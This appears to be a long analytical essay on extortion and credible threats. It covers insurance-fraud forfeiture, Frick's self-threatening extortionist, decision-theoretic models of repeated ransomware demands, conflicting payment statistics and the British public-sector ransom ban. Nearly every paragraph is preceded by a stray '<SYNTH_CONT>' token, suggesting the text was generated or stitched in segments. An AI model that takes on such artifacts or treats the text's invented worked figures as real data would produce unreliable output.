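The Act leaves the definition of fraud to the courts, and the insurer has to prove that fraud occurred. So d is the chance that the insurer discovers the lie and can also prove it. In 2025, Aviva failed to show that sabotage had caused a hotel's water tank to burst. Smith (2025), in *Flooded with doubt*, takes the case as a reminder that the threshold for proving fraud remains high.

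The *Versloot* case was about lies that don't enlarge a claim. In January 2010 a cargo ship's engine room flooded after the ship left a Lithuanian port, and the owners claimed about €3.2 million. One of the ship's managers told the insurers' solicitors that the crew had heard a flood alarm at noon but couldn't investigate because the ship was rolling. He thought this had probably happened, but nobody in the crew had told him so. He was frustrated by the insurers' delay and worried that they would look for defects in the ship. The trial judge found that the owners were entitled to the money whether or not the alarm had sounded, but he rejected the claim because of the lie. He called this result disproportionately harsh.

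The UK Supreme Court reversed this by four to one. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, accepted that an insured person shouldn't be able to make a one-way bet, in which he gains if the insurer believes his lie and loses nothing if it doesn't. But he thought this objection applied only to exaggerated claims. When the claim is valid, the lie gets the owner only what the insurer already owed him. The owner therefore forfeits the claim only if the lie matters to his right to recover on the facts as the court finds them.

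Lord Mance dissented. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he argued that the owner tells the lie to influence the insurer's view of what a court would decide. Lord Mance would have asked whether the lie significantly improved the owner's prospects when the owner told it.

The difference matters because an owner often doesn't know whether his claim is valid. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that the facts entitle him to payment. If he lies and the insurer believes him, it pays in full. If the lie is discovered, a court applying the majority's test still awards him payment whenever the true facts entitle him to it, so he is no worse off than if he had been honest. Before the facts are known, he does have a one-way bet. The manager in *Versloot* was in roughly this position, since he had been advised that the policy might not cover the damage if the owners were partly to blame.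 The majority judge the lie after the facts are established, whereas Lord Mance judges it from when the manager decided to tell it.

Lord Mance gave more weight to deterrence, but his view would have cost these owners €3.2 million that the insurers owed them. Lord Hughes, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that liars who are caught suffer in other ways. For instance, a court is less likely to believe the rest of their evidence. That helps to deter lying without taking away the whole claim.

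### How well forfeiture deters

Richards argues that the forfeiture rule is at best a weak deterrent. Judges have defended it by arguing that harsh penalties prevent fraud. Their argument resembles the economist Gary Becker's account of crime, in which offenders compare the gain from a crime with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection should then deter as well as a $1 million fine with a 0.1% chance, since both cost $1,000 on average. Detection is expensive, so it seems efficient to catch few offenders and punish them severely.

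Research on real offenders hasn't supported making up for a low chance of detection with a heavier penalty. Richards reports that the chance of detection matters much more than the size of the penalty, and that a penalty has little effect if people think either one is negligible. People judge the chance of detection by how easily they can think of someone an insurer caught, so a person who has padded one claim successfully will probably underestimate the danger next time. People also give too little weight to penalties that arrive months later, and tend to think bad luck happens to others. In one survey by the Association of British Insurers, 51% of respondents thought insurers were unlikely or very unlikely to detect fraud.

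That survey result weakens the case for forfeiture less than it seems to, because someone who calls detection "unlikely" may still put it at 20%, and Galloway's bet was a bad one unless the chance of detection was below 11%. The more serious problem is that a penalty can't deter people who have never heard of it. One of the judges in Galloway's case said that the rule deserved to be better known.

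Telling people about the penalty may therefore reduce exaggeration more than increasing it would. Richards describes a randomised trial in which four insurers sent half of their claimants an extra letter with the claim form. The letter reminded them of the penalties for fraud and told them that most people think padding a claim is wrong. Those who received it claimed about $300 less on average. The trial can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the moral appeal. But guilt, unlike forfeiture, can outweigh the £3,000 gain from claiming for an imaginary camera even when there is no chance of detection.

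Lord Sumption thought that doubts about the evidence had some force but were probably irrelevant. In his view, courts can rarely measure how their rules affect behaviour and have to rely on shared moral values and their own instincts about what motivates rational people. This is a reason for judges to keep an established rule, but it doesn't answer Richards's point that the rule may not achieve the purpose they give for it.

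### The cost of checking

Economists study this as a problem of costly verification, in which one side knows the size of a loss and the other can discover it only by paying for an inspection. Suppose an inspection costs the insurer £1,000 and always reveals the true loss. If the insurer still pays the true loss when it finds exaggeration, it has to inspect every claim, because at any lower rate the claimant gains on average by exaggerating. Under forfeiture, it needs to inspect only a little over 23% of £13,000 claims, at an average cost of about £231 per claim. It needs to inspect half of £20,000 claims.

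This works only if claimants expect the inspections to happen. Once all claimants are honest, every inspection wastes £1,000, so an insurer that decides claim by claim would rather pay without inspecting. Detecting a false £13,000 claim saves the whole £13,000, so a CDT insurer with no reputation to protect would inspect such claims only if it thought that more than 7.7% of them were exaggerated. Claimants who foresee this will start exaggerating again.

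An insurer can solve the problem by committing to a published inspection rate. A UDT insurer doesn't need to commit if claimants can forecast its policy, because it counts the false claims that its inspections prevent as well as the ones they find. Real insurers handle thousands of claims, so even a CDT insurer has a reason to be known for inspecting them.

False accusations make honest claimants poorer and weaken their reason to stay honest. Suppose that an honest claimant who is owed £10,000 has a 5% chance of losing her whole payout because the insurer mistakes her for a liar. Her honest claim is then worth £9,500 on average. To deter claimants like her from exaggerating their losses to £13,000, the insurer now has to detect at least 27% of such exaggerations, rather than 23%.

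The evidence on how often this happens is disputed. Feinman (2010), in *Delay, Deny, Defend*, describes a ten-year study of suspected fraud in Massachusetts. Insurers referred 17,274 cases to a state bureau, which investigated 3,349 of them and sent 552 to the authorities for possible prosecution. Only 368, about 2% of the cases insurers referred, turned out to involve criminal fraud. Many of the others may have been exaggerations that nobody could prove. But a hostile investigation can make a claimant who needs money for repairs give up on a genuine claim, and Feinman says insurers may then treat her withdrawal as further evidence of fraud.

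Feinman also points out that the best-known estimates of insurance fraud, such as $30 billion a year in the United States, come from the industry itself. Insurers have used those figures to campaign for new laws and for public money to enforce them. These campaigns are also demands backed by a claimed loss that the listener can't easily check.

An insurer could avoid inspections by assuming that everybody exaggerates. If most people add 30% to their losses, it could pay ten thirteenths of every claim. Someone who lost £10,000 and claimed £13,000 would then get the right amount, but an honest person who lost and claimed £10,000 would get only about £7,700, and would have to exaggerate to recover the full loss.

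### Frick's self-threatening extortionist

Insurers don't cover a loss that the policyholder causes deliberately. In the 1866 case behind the forfeiture rule, the judge thought it obvious that a man who set fire to his own house could not collect the insurance. In *What we owe to hypocrites*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2016) considers a loss that the claimant only threatens to cause. Jones, who has no friends or dependents, comes to your door with a pistol and credibly threatens to kill himself unless you pay him $20.

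Frick uses this case to argue against contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed its modern version. To test a principle, contractualists ask what objections individual people could raise to it on their own behalf. If a principle allowed you to refuse, Jones would be the only person it could harm, and he could avoid the harm by putting down the pistol. So he seems to have no good objection, and contractualism permits you to close the door.

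Frick thinks closing the door is wrong because you could prevent a death for a trivial sum. If Jones has no valid complaint and nobody else is affected, a theory based on individual complaints can't explain why it is wrong. Frick concludes that we have to appeal to the badness of the death itself, as consequentialists do.

In 2024, critics of Frick replied that contractualism gives the right answer. They claim only that you may refuse, not that you must. They assume that Jones is rational, doesn't need the money more than you do, and will be free to change his mind if you refuse. Their argument depends on comparing him with people in similar situations.

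| What Jones does | The critics' view |
|---|---|
| Threatens to kill himself with a pistol | You may refuse |
| Threatens to burn down his own valuable house, endangering nobody | You may refuse |
| Threatens to kill another man, Smith | You should pay |
| Locks himself into a bomb belt that only your $20 will reliably disarm | You should pay |
| Shoots himself after you refuse, and lies wounded at your door | You should help him |

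Jones has as much control over Smith's death as over his own, so his control can't be what excuses you from paying. He is also to blame for being in the bomb belt, so blame isn't enough to excuse you either. The critics argue that rational people are responsible for their own welfare as long as they can protect it with little or no sacrifice. Smith can't protect himself from Jones, and Jones can't protect himself once he is in the belt or wounded. But while Jones is only holding the pistol, nothing stops him from putting it away. The critics compare this to multiplying by zero, because if Jones can save himself without giving anything up, you have no duty to pay, however terrible the harm and however small the sum.

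A moral duty to save Smith need not be a legal one. The legal scholar Volokh argues for a right to defy criminal demands without liability for what the criminal does next, and thinks the law usually but not consistently recognises this right.

The critics' distinction gives Jones a reason to build the belt if he can predict that you would refuse him while he held a pistol but pay him once he was in the belt. The blackmailer in mechanical blackmail gained her power in the same way, by handing the decision to a machine. Treating a wounded Jones doesn't create this incentive, because he didn't come for medical treatment. The critics could accept this consequence and say that you still can't let a helpless man die, but their view would then protect you only against a Jones who hasn't thought of making his threat irrevocable.

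### Why the consequences favour a small payment

The critics also use the case against utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. On that view, it seems you should pay the $20. You should also let a doctor painlessly remove your little finger if Jones demands that instead, since a life is worth more than a finger. The critics think any theory with this result is mistaken.

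Utilitarians can answer that paying encourages more people to make such threats. The critics doubt that this changes the result. If thirty people refuse and Jones then shoots himself, they have saved $600 between them and he has lost his life. When someone pays, the money isn't wasted, because Jones gets it. We can also imagine that his visit happens only once and nobody else hears of it.

Invented figures support them on this point. Suppose you would give up $1,000,000 to prevent a stranger's death, and there is a 10% chance that Jones will shoot himself if you refuse. Refusing has an expected cost of $100,000, so a CDT agent with these values pays the $20. A UDT agent also considers whether being known to refuse would keep people like Jones away. If payment always prevents the death, refusing is the better policy only if it makes such visits at least 5,000 times rarer. If Jones asks for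 $10,000, refusing needs to make them only ten times rarer. As in mechanical blackmail, smaller demands are harder to refuse, but a UDT agent also has to consider the larger demands that its willingness to pay will attract.

All this assumes that you care whether Jones lives. Someone indifferent to him loses nothing if he carries out his threat, so the threat doesn't meet Armstrong's conditions for extortion. *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* (Lai, 2024) discusses such cases as "moral blackmail", the philosopher Simon Keller's term for leaving someone with a choice between doing what you want and doing something wrong. In one example, a man leaves his dog on the doorstep of a neighbour who has refused to look after it, knowing that she would never let it die. Lai objects that moral blackmail works only on people who care about doing right, and that it rewards those who exploit them.

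### A sincere, mistaken or exaggerating Jones

You can't tell from the doorstep whether Jones is the rational man Frick's critics describe. Even they wonder whether a sane person could credibly threaten to kill himself over $20. If Jones is ill or in despair, something prevents him from looking after himself, and they agree that he may have a strong claim to help.

Suppose Jones is sincere and was already planning to kill himself before he thought of asking you for anything. The legal scholar Elhauge (2015), in *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings*, distinguishes threats that people create in order to make a demand from warnings about what they would do anyway. Jones is then giving a warning. His death is part of the default, so paying him wouldn't be giving in to extortion, and a reputation for refusing wouldn't keep him safe, though $20 probably wouldn't either. He needs someone to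 stay with him, get the pistol away from him if they safely can, and call for help.

The mugger might instead be mistaken, believing that a moneylender will hurt him tonight unless he finds $20, when the lender has already written to cancel the debt. The loss he fears isn't real, but he may still use the pistol. Showing him the lender's letter would help more than paying him, though you might reasonably give him the money if there were no time to explain. Insurance law also separates mistakes from lies. A policyholder who honestly overvalues a stolen camera hasn't made a fraudulent claim, so she can still recover what it was worth.

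The hardest case is one where Jones is in real distress but exaggerates it. Psychologists use "catastrophising" to mean treating a setback as a disaster. People often do this sincerely, but it can also be a way to get payment or attention. The sincere and strategic forms are hard to tell apart, because someone who gets more help whenever he makes his situation sound worse may start to exaggerate without planning to deceive anyone, and may even come to believe what he says.

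Neither of the insurer's rules works well here. Nobody can inspect distress as they would a burgled house, so the chance of detecting exaggeration is low. Forfeiture would also be cruel, because a policyholder can usually recover from losing a £10,000 claim, but a man we ignore because he exaggerated last time may die. The same danger makes it unwise to discount all suicide threats by an average amount. If five in a hundred people who threaten to kill themselves would really do so, treating each threat as 5% serious would mean doing too little for those five and too much for the rest.

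### Helping without rewarding the demand

If we pay in proportion to the loss that people report, they have a reason to exaggerate, but if we pay nothing, people with real losses go uncompensated. One solution is to base the payment on something the claimant can't influence. Some insurance, for example, pays a fixed sum when a river gauge reaches a certain height, whatever damage the policyholder reports. She gains nothing by claiming for a camera she never owned, but if the sum is £10,000 and the flood cost her £20,000, she has to bear half the loss herself.

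Another way is to offer help that is worth much more to someone in real trouble than to someone pretending. If you answer Jones's threat by sitting with him and calling a crisis service, you may save his life if he is suicidal, while if he only wanted $20 he has wasted his evening and will probably try something else. This takes more of your time than handing over the money would, but it doesn't make the threat profitable, and you don't need to know beforehand whether he means it.

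Company and attention can be rewards too. If Jones is lonely and people visit him only when he threatens to die, visiting him then will encourage further threats. His incentive is the difference between what he gets with a threat and what he would get without one. His neighbours can reduce it by visiting less when he makes threats, though he might then die, or by visiting more when he doesn't. Similarly, if you would lend him $20 when he asked politely, he gains nothing by bringing a pistol.

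This also explains why it can be right to meet a demand backed by a threat of self-harm. Lai (2026), in *Extortions, Threats To Self-Harm, and Resistance*, agrees with Frick's critics that a mere threat can't make other people responsible for someone's welfare. But injustice may leave a person unable to protect himself without unreasonable sacrifice, and the other side may already have a duty to do what he demands. A prisoner who refuses food until the guards stop beating him is asking for something they owed him before he stopped eating. If they give in, he gets no more than he should have had by default.

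But people disagree about what they owe each other. In the earlier article, Lai defends climate activists who locked themselves to a coal railway, on the assumption that the mining company already had a duty to stop exporting coal. Lai condemns anti-abortion activists who chained themselves together inside a clinic, on the assumption that its staff had no duty to stop work. Both groups presumably thought they were demanding only what was right. Their willingness to be hurt shows how strongly they believed this, but it can't prove that the duty exists, just as the figure a policyholder claims can't prove how much she lost.

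## Ransomware demands that return after payment

An extorter has to convince his victim both that he will carry out the threat if she refuses and that he will leave her alone if she pays. Jones, for example, could take your $20 and come back for more the next evening. In mechanical blackmail, a program makes the threat credible, and the story assumes that one payment stops the program for good. Real blackmailers can keep copies and demand payment again. A victim who expects this gains little by paying the first time, so an extorter may fail if his victims believe his threat but don't trust him to stop.

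Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, models a blackmailer who can't commit to not asking for more, however much he has already received. Extortion can still succeed under some conditions, but the blackmailer then receives a premium that makes it worthwhile to keep quiet instead of taking the money and revealing the secret anyway.

### Why a single payment may buy nothing

In *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002), the economists Shavell and Spier study an extorter who can't commit either to carrying out his threat or to dropping it. Their results depend on whether he would gain by carrying it out. Suppose a photographer could sell his pictures of a husband's affair to a newspaper for $10,000, and publication would cost the husband $100,000. If the husband pays $20,000 for silence, the photographer would still gain $10,000 by selling the pictures to the newspaper the next day.

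Smaller payments that continue indefinitely can work, because the photographer loses the rest of them if he sells. A set of lecture slides, *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), calculates how large they have to be. Let b be the extorter's gain from carrying out the threat, v the victim's loss, and δ the value today of a dollar paid one period later. An endless stream of payments p is worth p/(1 − δ) today, so p has to satisfy

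(1 − δ)b ≤ p ≤ (1 − δ)v.

If δ is 0.99 for a month's delay, the husband pays between $100 and $1,000 a month. At $100 the photographer would do just as well by selling, and at $1,000 the husband would do just as well by being exposed. If the husband ever pays less than the usual sum, both men expect the payments to stop, so the photographer sells.

This arrangement fails if both men know when it will end. Suppose they knew that the pictures would be worthless after December. The photographer would sell them in December whether or not the husband paid, so the husband wouldn't pay. With no December payment to expect, the photographer would have no reason to hold the pictures in November. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so he would sell at once.

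In Shavell and Spier's model, an extorter can't get any money, even over an unlimited time, if carrying out his threat would leave him worse off. Armstrong's definition of extortion requires that it would, so a racketeer who gains nothing by burning down a shop needs a way to make the threat believable.

An extortionist can make threats credible by investing in violence before approaching anyone. In Konrad and Skaperdas (1997), *Credible threats in extortion*, a gang does this, and its potential victims are unsure how much it has invested. No extortion takes place when there are few potential victims, but when there are many, extortion and some violence always occur in equilibrium. A reputation can also make threats credible. Dal Bó describes a corrupt judge who has an incentive to become known for sentencing defendants more harshly than they deserve if they don't bribe her.

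A third method is to divide the harm into small pieces. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, the economists Michael Schwarz and Konstantin Sonin (2004) model a country that threatens a war that would hurt both sides. Threatening outright war gains it nothing. But if it can visibly take steps that each carry a small risk of war, it may be able to extract everything the weaker side would pay for peace. Criminals who have stolen a million customer records can do something similar by publishing a few at a time. Schwarz and Sonin also find that a lump sum is a poor way to buy peace, and mention medieval cities that paid stronger neighbours annually.

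Victims who foresee later demands will pay less at the start. Choi and Thum (1998), in *The Economics of Repeated Extortion*, describe an official who sells licences to entrepreneurs and can demand more once they have invested. Suppose that opening a shop costs $50,000 and that the shop then earns $80,000 in each of two periods. In the second period the $50,000 is already spent, so the official can demand the whole $80,000. Foreseeing this, the shopkeeper won't open unless the first demand is at most $30,000, which leaves enough from the first period to cover the cost of opening. The official ends up with the same revenue as one who could have promised not to raise the price. The promise matters more if entrepreneurs can choose how to invest, because without it they protect themselves by choosing businesses that are cheap to abandon.

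Demands on some real victims have risen much faster. In 1966, after Gulf Oil had invested $200 million in South Korea, the ruling party asked it for $1 million towards an election campaign. Four years later, the party asked for $10 million for another election.

### The cost of always paying

Suppose that each payment of r leads to another demand of the same size with probability s. Someone who always pays can expect to pay a total of C, where C = r + sC, so

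C = r/(1 − s).

If r is $100,000 and s is 0.37, this comes to about $158,700. The next table shows how the total rises with s.

| Chance of another demand | Average total paid | Chance of at least three demands |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | $128,200 | 5% |
| 37% | $158,700 | 14% |
| 50% | $200,000 | 25% |
| 80% | $500,000 | 64% |

A CDT victim counts the cost of later demands because paying causes them. If refusing would cost it L once and for all, it pays only when L is more than r/(1 − s). It therefore refuses some demands that it would have paid if they came only once. But the calculation is the same after each payment, since the money already spent is gone either way. If L is $400,000, a CDT victim that has already spent $400,000 on four payments will still pay a fifth demand. With s at 0.37, about one payer in 50 receives a fifth demand.

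A UDT agent also considers how its policy affects s and whether anyone makes the first demand. A gang that expects a victim to pay once and then refuse has no reason to return. UDT can therefore favour paying once if the gang would attack anyway and can predict the later refusal. FDT recommends the same if the agent is choosing among policies. An EDT agent treats its own payment as evidence about how similar organisations behave, but once a demand has arrived, it no longer considers that a different policy might have prevented the attack.

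An extorter who can't promise to stay away doesn't necessarily earn less. If $1,000,000 is at stake and the chance s that the gang returns after each payment is 0.37, a well-informed victim will pay at most $630,000 each time instead of $1,000,000 once. The gang collects $1,000,000 on average in both cases, much as Choi and Thum's official does. It earns less only if victims overestimate the chance that it will return or can't afford to keep paying.

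The sensible limit on payment also depends on what the money buys. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that she can't open them, and the gangs that use it now often steal a copy of the data first. A victim who pays for the key to her files can test it, and the gang can't take it back. If she pays the gang to delete its copy, she can't check that it did. Victims who sometimes paid for keys but never for deletion would avoid the worst of the repeated demands, though paying for a key still rewards the gang for the attack.

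### Ransomware with a reputation

*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models the two credibility problems with separate terms. The attacker's trust level, τ, rises when the attacker releases the files after payment and falls when it doesn't. The credibility of its threats, κ, rises when the attacker punishes a victim who refuses. In the model, releasing the files costs the attacker slightly more than deleting them.

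If the attacker can't build trust, it deletes the files even after payment, because that is cheaper than releasing them. The victim foresees this and refuses to pay, and the attacker destroys the files to make its next threat more credible. Suppose instead that releasing the files costs $2,000, and that the attacker's future income rises by $5,000 if it keeps its word and falls by $5,000 if it doesn't. The attacker then gains $3,000 by releasing the files and loses $5,000 by deleting them. A victim who knows this pays if she can afford the ransom and it is less than the data is worth.

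Delay reduces what the attacker can charge. Suppose an attack will cost a factory $50,000 a day for 20 days unless the factory gets its files back. On the first day it would pay up to $1,000,000, but after eight days it has already lost $400,000, so its limit is $600,000. Zhang and colleagues use this to design an automated negotiation that reaches a price quickly without either side revealing its limit.

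They suggest that insurers or other third parties could run a reputation system for attackers. This would help someone whose files are already locked, but it would also make ransomware more profitable, because they find that a rational victim never pays an attacker she can't trust. Potential victims as a group may be better off if gangs are known to be untrustworthy. The game also doesn't include a second demand, because the attacker's last move is to release or delete the files. Modeling a gang that returns the files but keeps a copy to use later would require another stage.

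López-Morales (2026), in *Orbital Escalation*, studies a demand that grows while the victim waits. An attacker takes control of a satellite, and the operator can act only when it passes over a ground station. The ransom at pass k is

R_k = R_0 + (k − 1)ΔR,

where R_0 is the first demand and ΔR is a fixed step. At each pass the operator can pay, wait, try to recover the satellite, or refuse and lose it. The model finds the cheapest choice by working backwards from the last pass.

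In the fictional example, a GPS III satellite is worth $450 million to its operator. The attacker demands $112.5 million, raises the demand by $6 million at each pass, and gives the operator four passes. Each pass without the satellite costs the operator $3 million. The operator can try a safe mode that takes two passes and works 90% of the time, and a special command that takes one pass and works 40% of the time. Each costs $10,000 and can be tried only once.

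With these figures, the operator should try safe mode first, then the command, and pay $130.5 million at the fourth pass if both fail. This plan costs about $14.1 million on average, against $112.5 million for paying at once. The operator pays only 6% of the time, so the attacker collects about $7.8 million on average. The attacker spent $14 million breaking into the satellite, so it loses money on average. The rising ransom hardly matters here because the operator has a good chance of recovering without paying.

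The model assumes that payment ends the game. If each payment of $130.5 million had a 37% chance of leading to another demand of the same size, paying at the fourth pass would cost about $207 million on average. That is still less than the satellite is worth, and paying remains cheaper until the chance of another demand passes 71%. But the model starts once the attacker has control. An operator who would never pay loses about $33.3 million per attack on average, so that policy is better if it prevents more than about 58% of attacks.

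### What share of victims pay

The security company Proofpoint (2026) surveyed 953 full-time security professionals in 12 countries in March and April 2026. Of the organisations affected by ransomware, 54% had paid, and 37% of those had faced a second demand. The results vary widely between countries. In the United States, 93% of affected organisations had paid. In Britain, 58% had paid, according to ITPro's *Companies are still paying ransoms to cyber criminals despite official advice*, and 22% of those that paid faced a second demand.

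The blockchain research company Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments to criminals, found a much lower rate. In 2025, 28% of victims paid, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis had identified about $820 million in payments and expected the total to reach $900 million as it found more. The number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by 50%.

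These figures measure different things. Proofpoint asked staff what had happened at their organisations, and an organisation attacked several times counts as a payer even if it paid only once. If victims pay after 28% of attacks, and each organisation suffers two unrelated attacks, 48% of organisations will have paid. The survey may also have missed minor attacks that nobody remembered or thought worth reporting, and the victims of those attacks had little reason to pay.

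Chainalysis relies partly on the websites where gangs name their victims. Gangs usually name victims to pressure them into paying, so organisations that pay quickly may never appear. According to the SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less*, a rise in these posts could mean that more victims are refusing to pay, which forces gangs to carry out more threats. Some posts are also false. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Chainalysis quotes a response firm that saw gangs reposting old victims and copying names from rival sites. Invented victims never pay, so they lower the measured payment rate.

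A moderate bias in either source is enough to explain the gap. If 28% of victims pay, but payers are three times as likely as refusers to appear in the survey, 54% of the victims surveyed will have paid. If instead 54% of victims pay, but refusers are three times as likely as payers to appear in Chainalysis's count, the payment rate in that count will be 28%.

Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) gives a payment rate of about 20% for the last quarter of 2025, the lowest the firm has recorded. Its earlier figures were mostly between 25% and 35%. Coveware helps organisations respond to attacks and counts only the cases it handles. Its clients have expert advice, which usually discourages payment, so other victims may pay more often. Chainalysis's rate fell from 63% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware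 Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Both companies report a decline, but I wouldn't put much weight on the size of Chainalysis's drop, because a change in the number of false or repeated claims could produce part of it.

Sources disagree even on whether the typical ransom payment is rising or falling. Chainalysis found that the median payment more than quadrupled in 2025, to about $60,000. Coveware's median more than doubled in one quarter, to $325,000. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), which surveyed 2,158 people at organisations hit by ransomware, found that the median fell.

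The best source independent of security companies is the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports from financial institutions. FinCEN (2025) counted 4,194 ransomware incidents between 2022 and 2024, with more than $2.1 billion in payments, or about $500,000 per incident. Payments peaked at about $1.1 billion in 2023. These institutions mostly see victims who try to pay, so their reports are a poor guide to how many refuse.

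### Whether payment ends the matter

Proofpoint's 37% is also an uncertain estimate of s. It is the share of payers who faced a second demand, but the formula uses the chance of another demand after every payment and assumes that each demand is as large as the first. To know how much of the risk comes from paying, we would also need to know how often gangs come back to victims who refused. Gangs also put more pressure on people who haven't paid, for example by contacting their employees and customers.

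There are still good reasons to think that victims who pay attract further demands. Experts told The Record that criminals often break agreements to delete data, and that they are more likely to attack a victim again once they know the victim will pay. Coveware reports that gangs keep stolen data and use it to extort the same victim months or years later. Payment doesn't always restore access to data either. IT Brew's *Paying a ransom doesn't stop cybercriminals* reports that 56% of companies in the Proofpoint survey that paid one ransom regained access.

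The history of one gang, CL0P, suggests that victims have learned from this. CL0P looks for an unknown flaw in software that many organisations use to transfer or store files, steals data from as many of them as possible, and writes to each one to demand payment. It doesn't lock any files, so a victim who pays gets only a promise about the stolen data. The percentages here are Coveware's estimates, except the last, which covers only Coveware's own cases.

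| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | 25% | More than 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | — |

In 2025 the CL0P gang attacked Oracle's business software. The stolen data was often sensitive and victims usually couldn't work out what had been taken, which should have helped the gang, but few victims replied. Coveware attributes this to a better understanding of what payment buys. A company that pays still has to notify regulators and may still face lawsuits.

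Attackers' income appears to have held up better than the falling percentages suggest. By the table's estimates, MOVEit produced more payers than Accellion, although the share that paid was a tenth as large. Coveware says that attacks based only on stolen data continue because they are cheap and easy to scale up. In its own cases, about 25% of victims of such attacks still paid for the attackers' promises in the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than the rate for all attacks.

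A gang that plans to attack many more victims has a reason to keep its word. If it expects to demand $100,000 from each of 100 later victims, a reputation for breaking its word that lowers the payment rate by one percentage point costs it $100,000, as much as a successful second demand would bring in. But some analysts count as many as 85 active extortion groups, many of them small, and a group that may soon disband or change its name has little reputation to lose. Coveware thinks gangs are revisiting known victims more often because fewer new ones pay. If so, repeat demands reduce trust in gangs, which leads fewer new victims to pay and gangs to make more repeat demands.

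### The British ban on payment

The British government announced on 3 December 2026 that it would ban hospitals, councils, schools and the rest of the public sector from paying ransomware demands. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, the ban will also cover operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* cites a BBC report that the ban will also apply to demands based only on stolen data.

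Private companies outside these sectors can still pay. CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* explains that medium and large ones will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and tell the authorities if they pay a ransom. In July 2025 the government also proposed that businesses notify it before paying, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the December announcement didn't mention this.

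The measures are not yet law; the government intends to put them into its National Security Bill but has given no timetable. Organisations that break the ban could face fines or other sanctions, though the announcement doesn't describe how the government will enforce it. IT-Administrator's *UK: Kein Geld mehr für Erpresser* points out that North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying since 2022, although the government calls its ban the first of its kind.

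The ban legally binds organisations to a policy of refusing to pay, which they might otherwise abandon. The government argues that criminals will lose interest in targets that can't pay. In a 2025 consultation, 72% of respondents supported a targeted ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered, according to Mondaq. Central government already forbids its own departments to pay.

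A voluntary policy against paying ransoms is hard to keep. ITPro cites research by the data security company Cohesity in which 94% of British companies said they had a policy of not paying, while 97% paid anyway. The 97% figure is far above Proofpoint's 58%, so it may reflect an unusual sample, but a policy that companies abandon when a demand arrives doesn't protect them from a gang that expects them to pay. A hospital that follows CDT may support a ban on payments before an attack and still want to pay once its systems are down.

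The penalty has to be large enough to change that decision. Suppose a hospital faces a demand for £100,000, with a 37% chance of another after each payment, and would lose £1,000,000 by refusing. Paying costs it about £159,000 on average, so a fine has to be above £841,000 to make refusal cheaper. If the authorities would discover only half of such payments, it has to be above £1.68 million. The fine would come out of the budget of a public service that criminals had just attacked, and some respondents to the consultation worried about punishing victims a second time. The government's £90 million for cyber defence is for small and medium-sized businesses, so it doesn't reduce the hospital's loss from refusing.

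### Refusers whom attackers can't recognise

The law can make hospitals refuse to pay, but it protects them from attack only if gangs take notice. Armstrong describes a similar problem, which he calls communal blackmail, in *Blackmail, continued*. His example is American prosecutors who threaten defendants with enormous sentences to make them plead guilty to lesser charges. When a defendant refuses, the prosecutors sometimes have to go to trial and seek the full sentence to keep the threat believable. A defendant who announces that she will never accept such a deal may therefore be made an example to frighten the others.

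If every defendant followed UDT, they would all refuse and nobody would make the threat. If people were perfectly rational and could read one another's minds, punishing a UDT agent would not frighten people who don't follow UDT, so prosecutors would leave UDT agents alone. Neither condition holds, and Armstrong concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in.

Some invented figures show how little a minority of refusers can achieve. Suppose a gang spends $5,000 on each attack, demands $100,000, and spends another $1,000 publishing the data of each victim who refuses. If it can't tell in advance who will refuse, its average profit per attack is as follows.

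| Share of victims who refuse | Gang's average profit per attack |
|---|---|
| 20% | $74,800 |
| 50% | $44,500 |
| 72% | $22,280 |
| 80% | $14,200 |
| 95% | −$950 |

The attacks stay profitable until about 94% of victims refuse. In mechanical blackmail, a much smaller share of refusers could put the blackmailer out of business because each refusal ruined her, whereas a ransomware gang loses only a few thousand dollars per refusal. Each refuser in this example bears the whole loss from her refusal, while the small reduction in the gang's profit benefits every potential victim.

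If the gang can recognise refusers, it leaves them alone however few they are, because it loses $6,000 by attacking one. One reader of *Blackmail, continued* made this point, and another added that the other victims must know the gang can recognise refusers. Otherwise, when they see a refuser go unpunished, they may conclude that refusing is safe for them too, and the gang has to punish the refuser to keep them paying.

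A legal ban meets that second condition better than a private policy does. Anyone can identify a hospital, and its legal status is harder to fake than a reputation for toughness. Private companies also know that the hospital refused because the law gave it no choice, so a gang could leave British hospitals alone without suggesting that it would do the same for a private company that refused.

But refusing to pay can deter gangs only if they consider how victims will respond. A third reader compared the prosecutors to a simple script that threatens every defendant and punishes those who don't plead guilty, regardless of any signals the defendants send. Others replied that prosecutors follow this script because it works, so a few refusals wouldn't change it, but a large enough change in prosecutors' incentives would.

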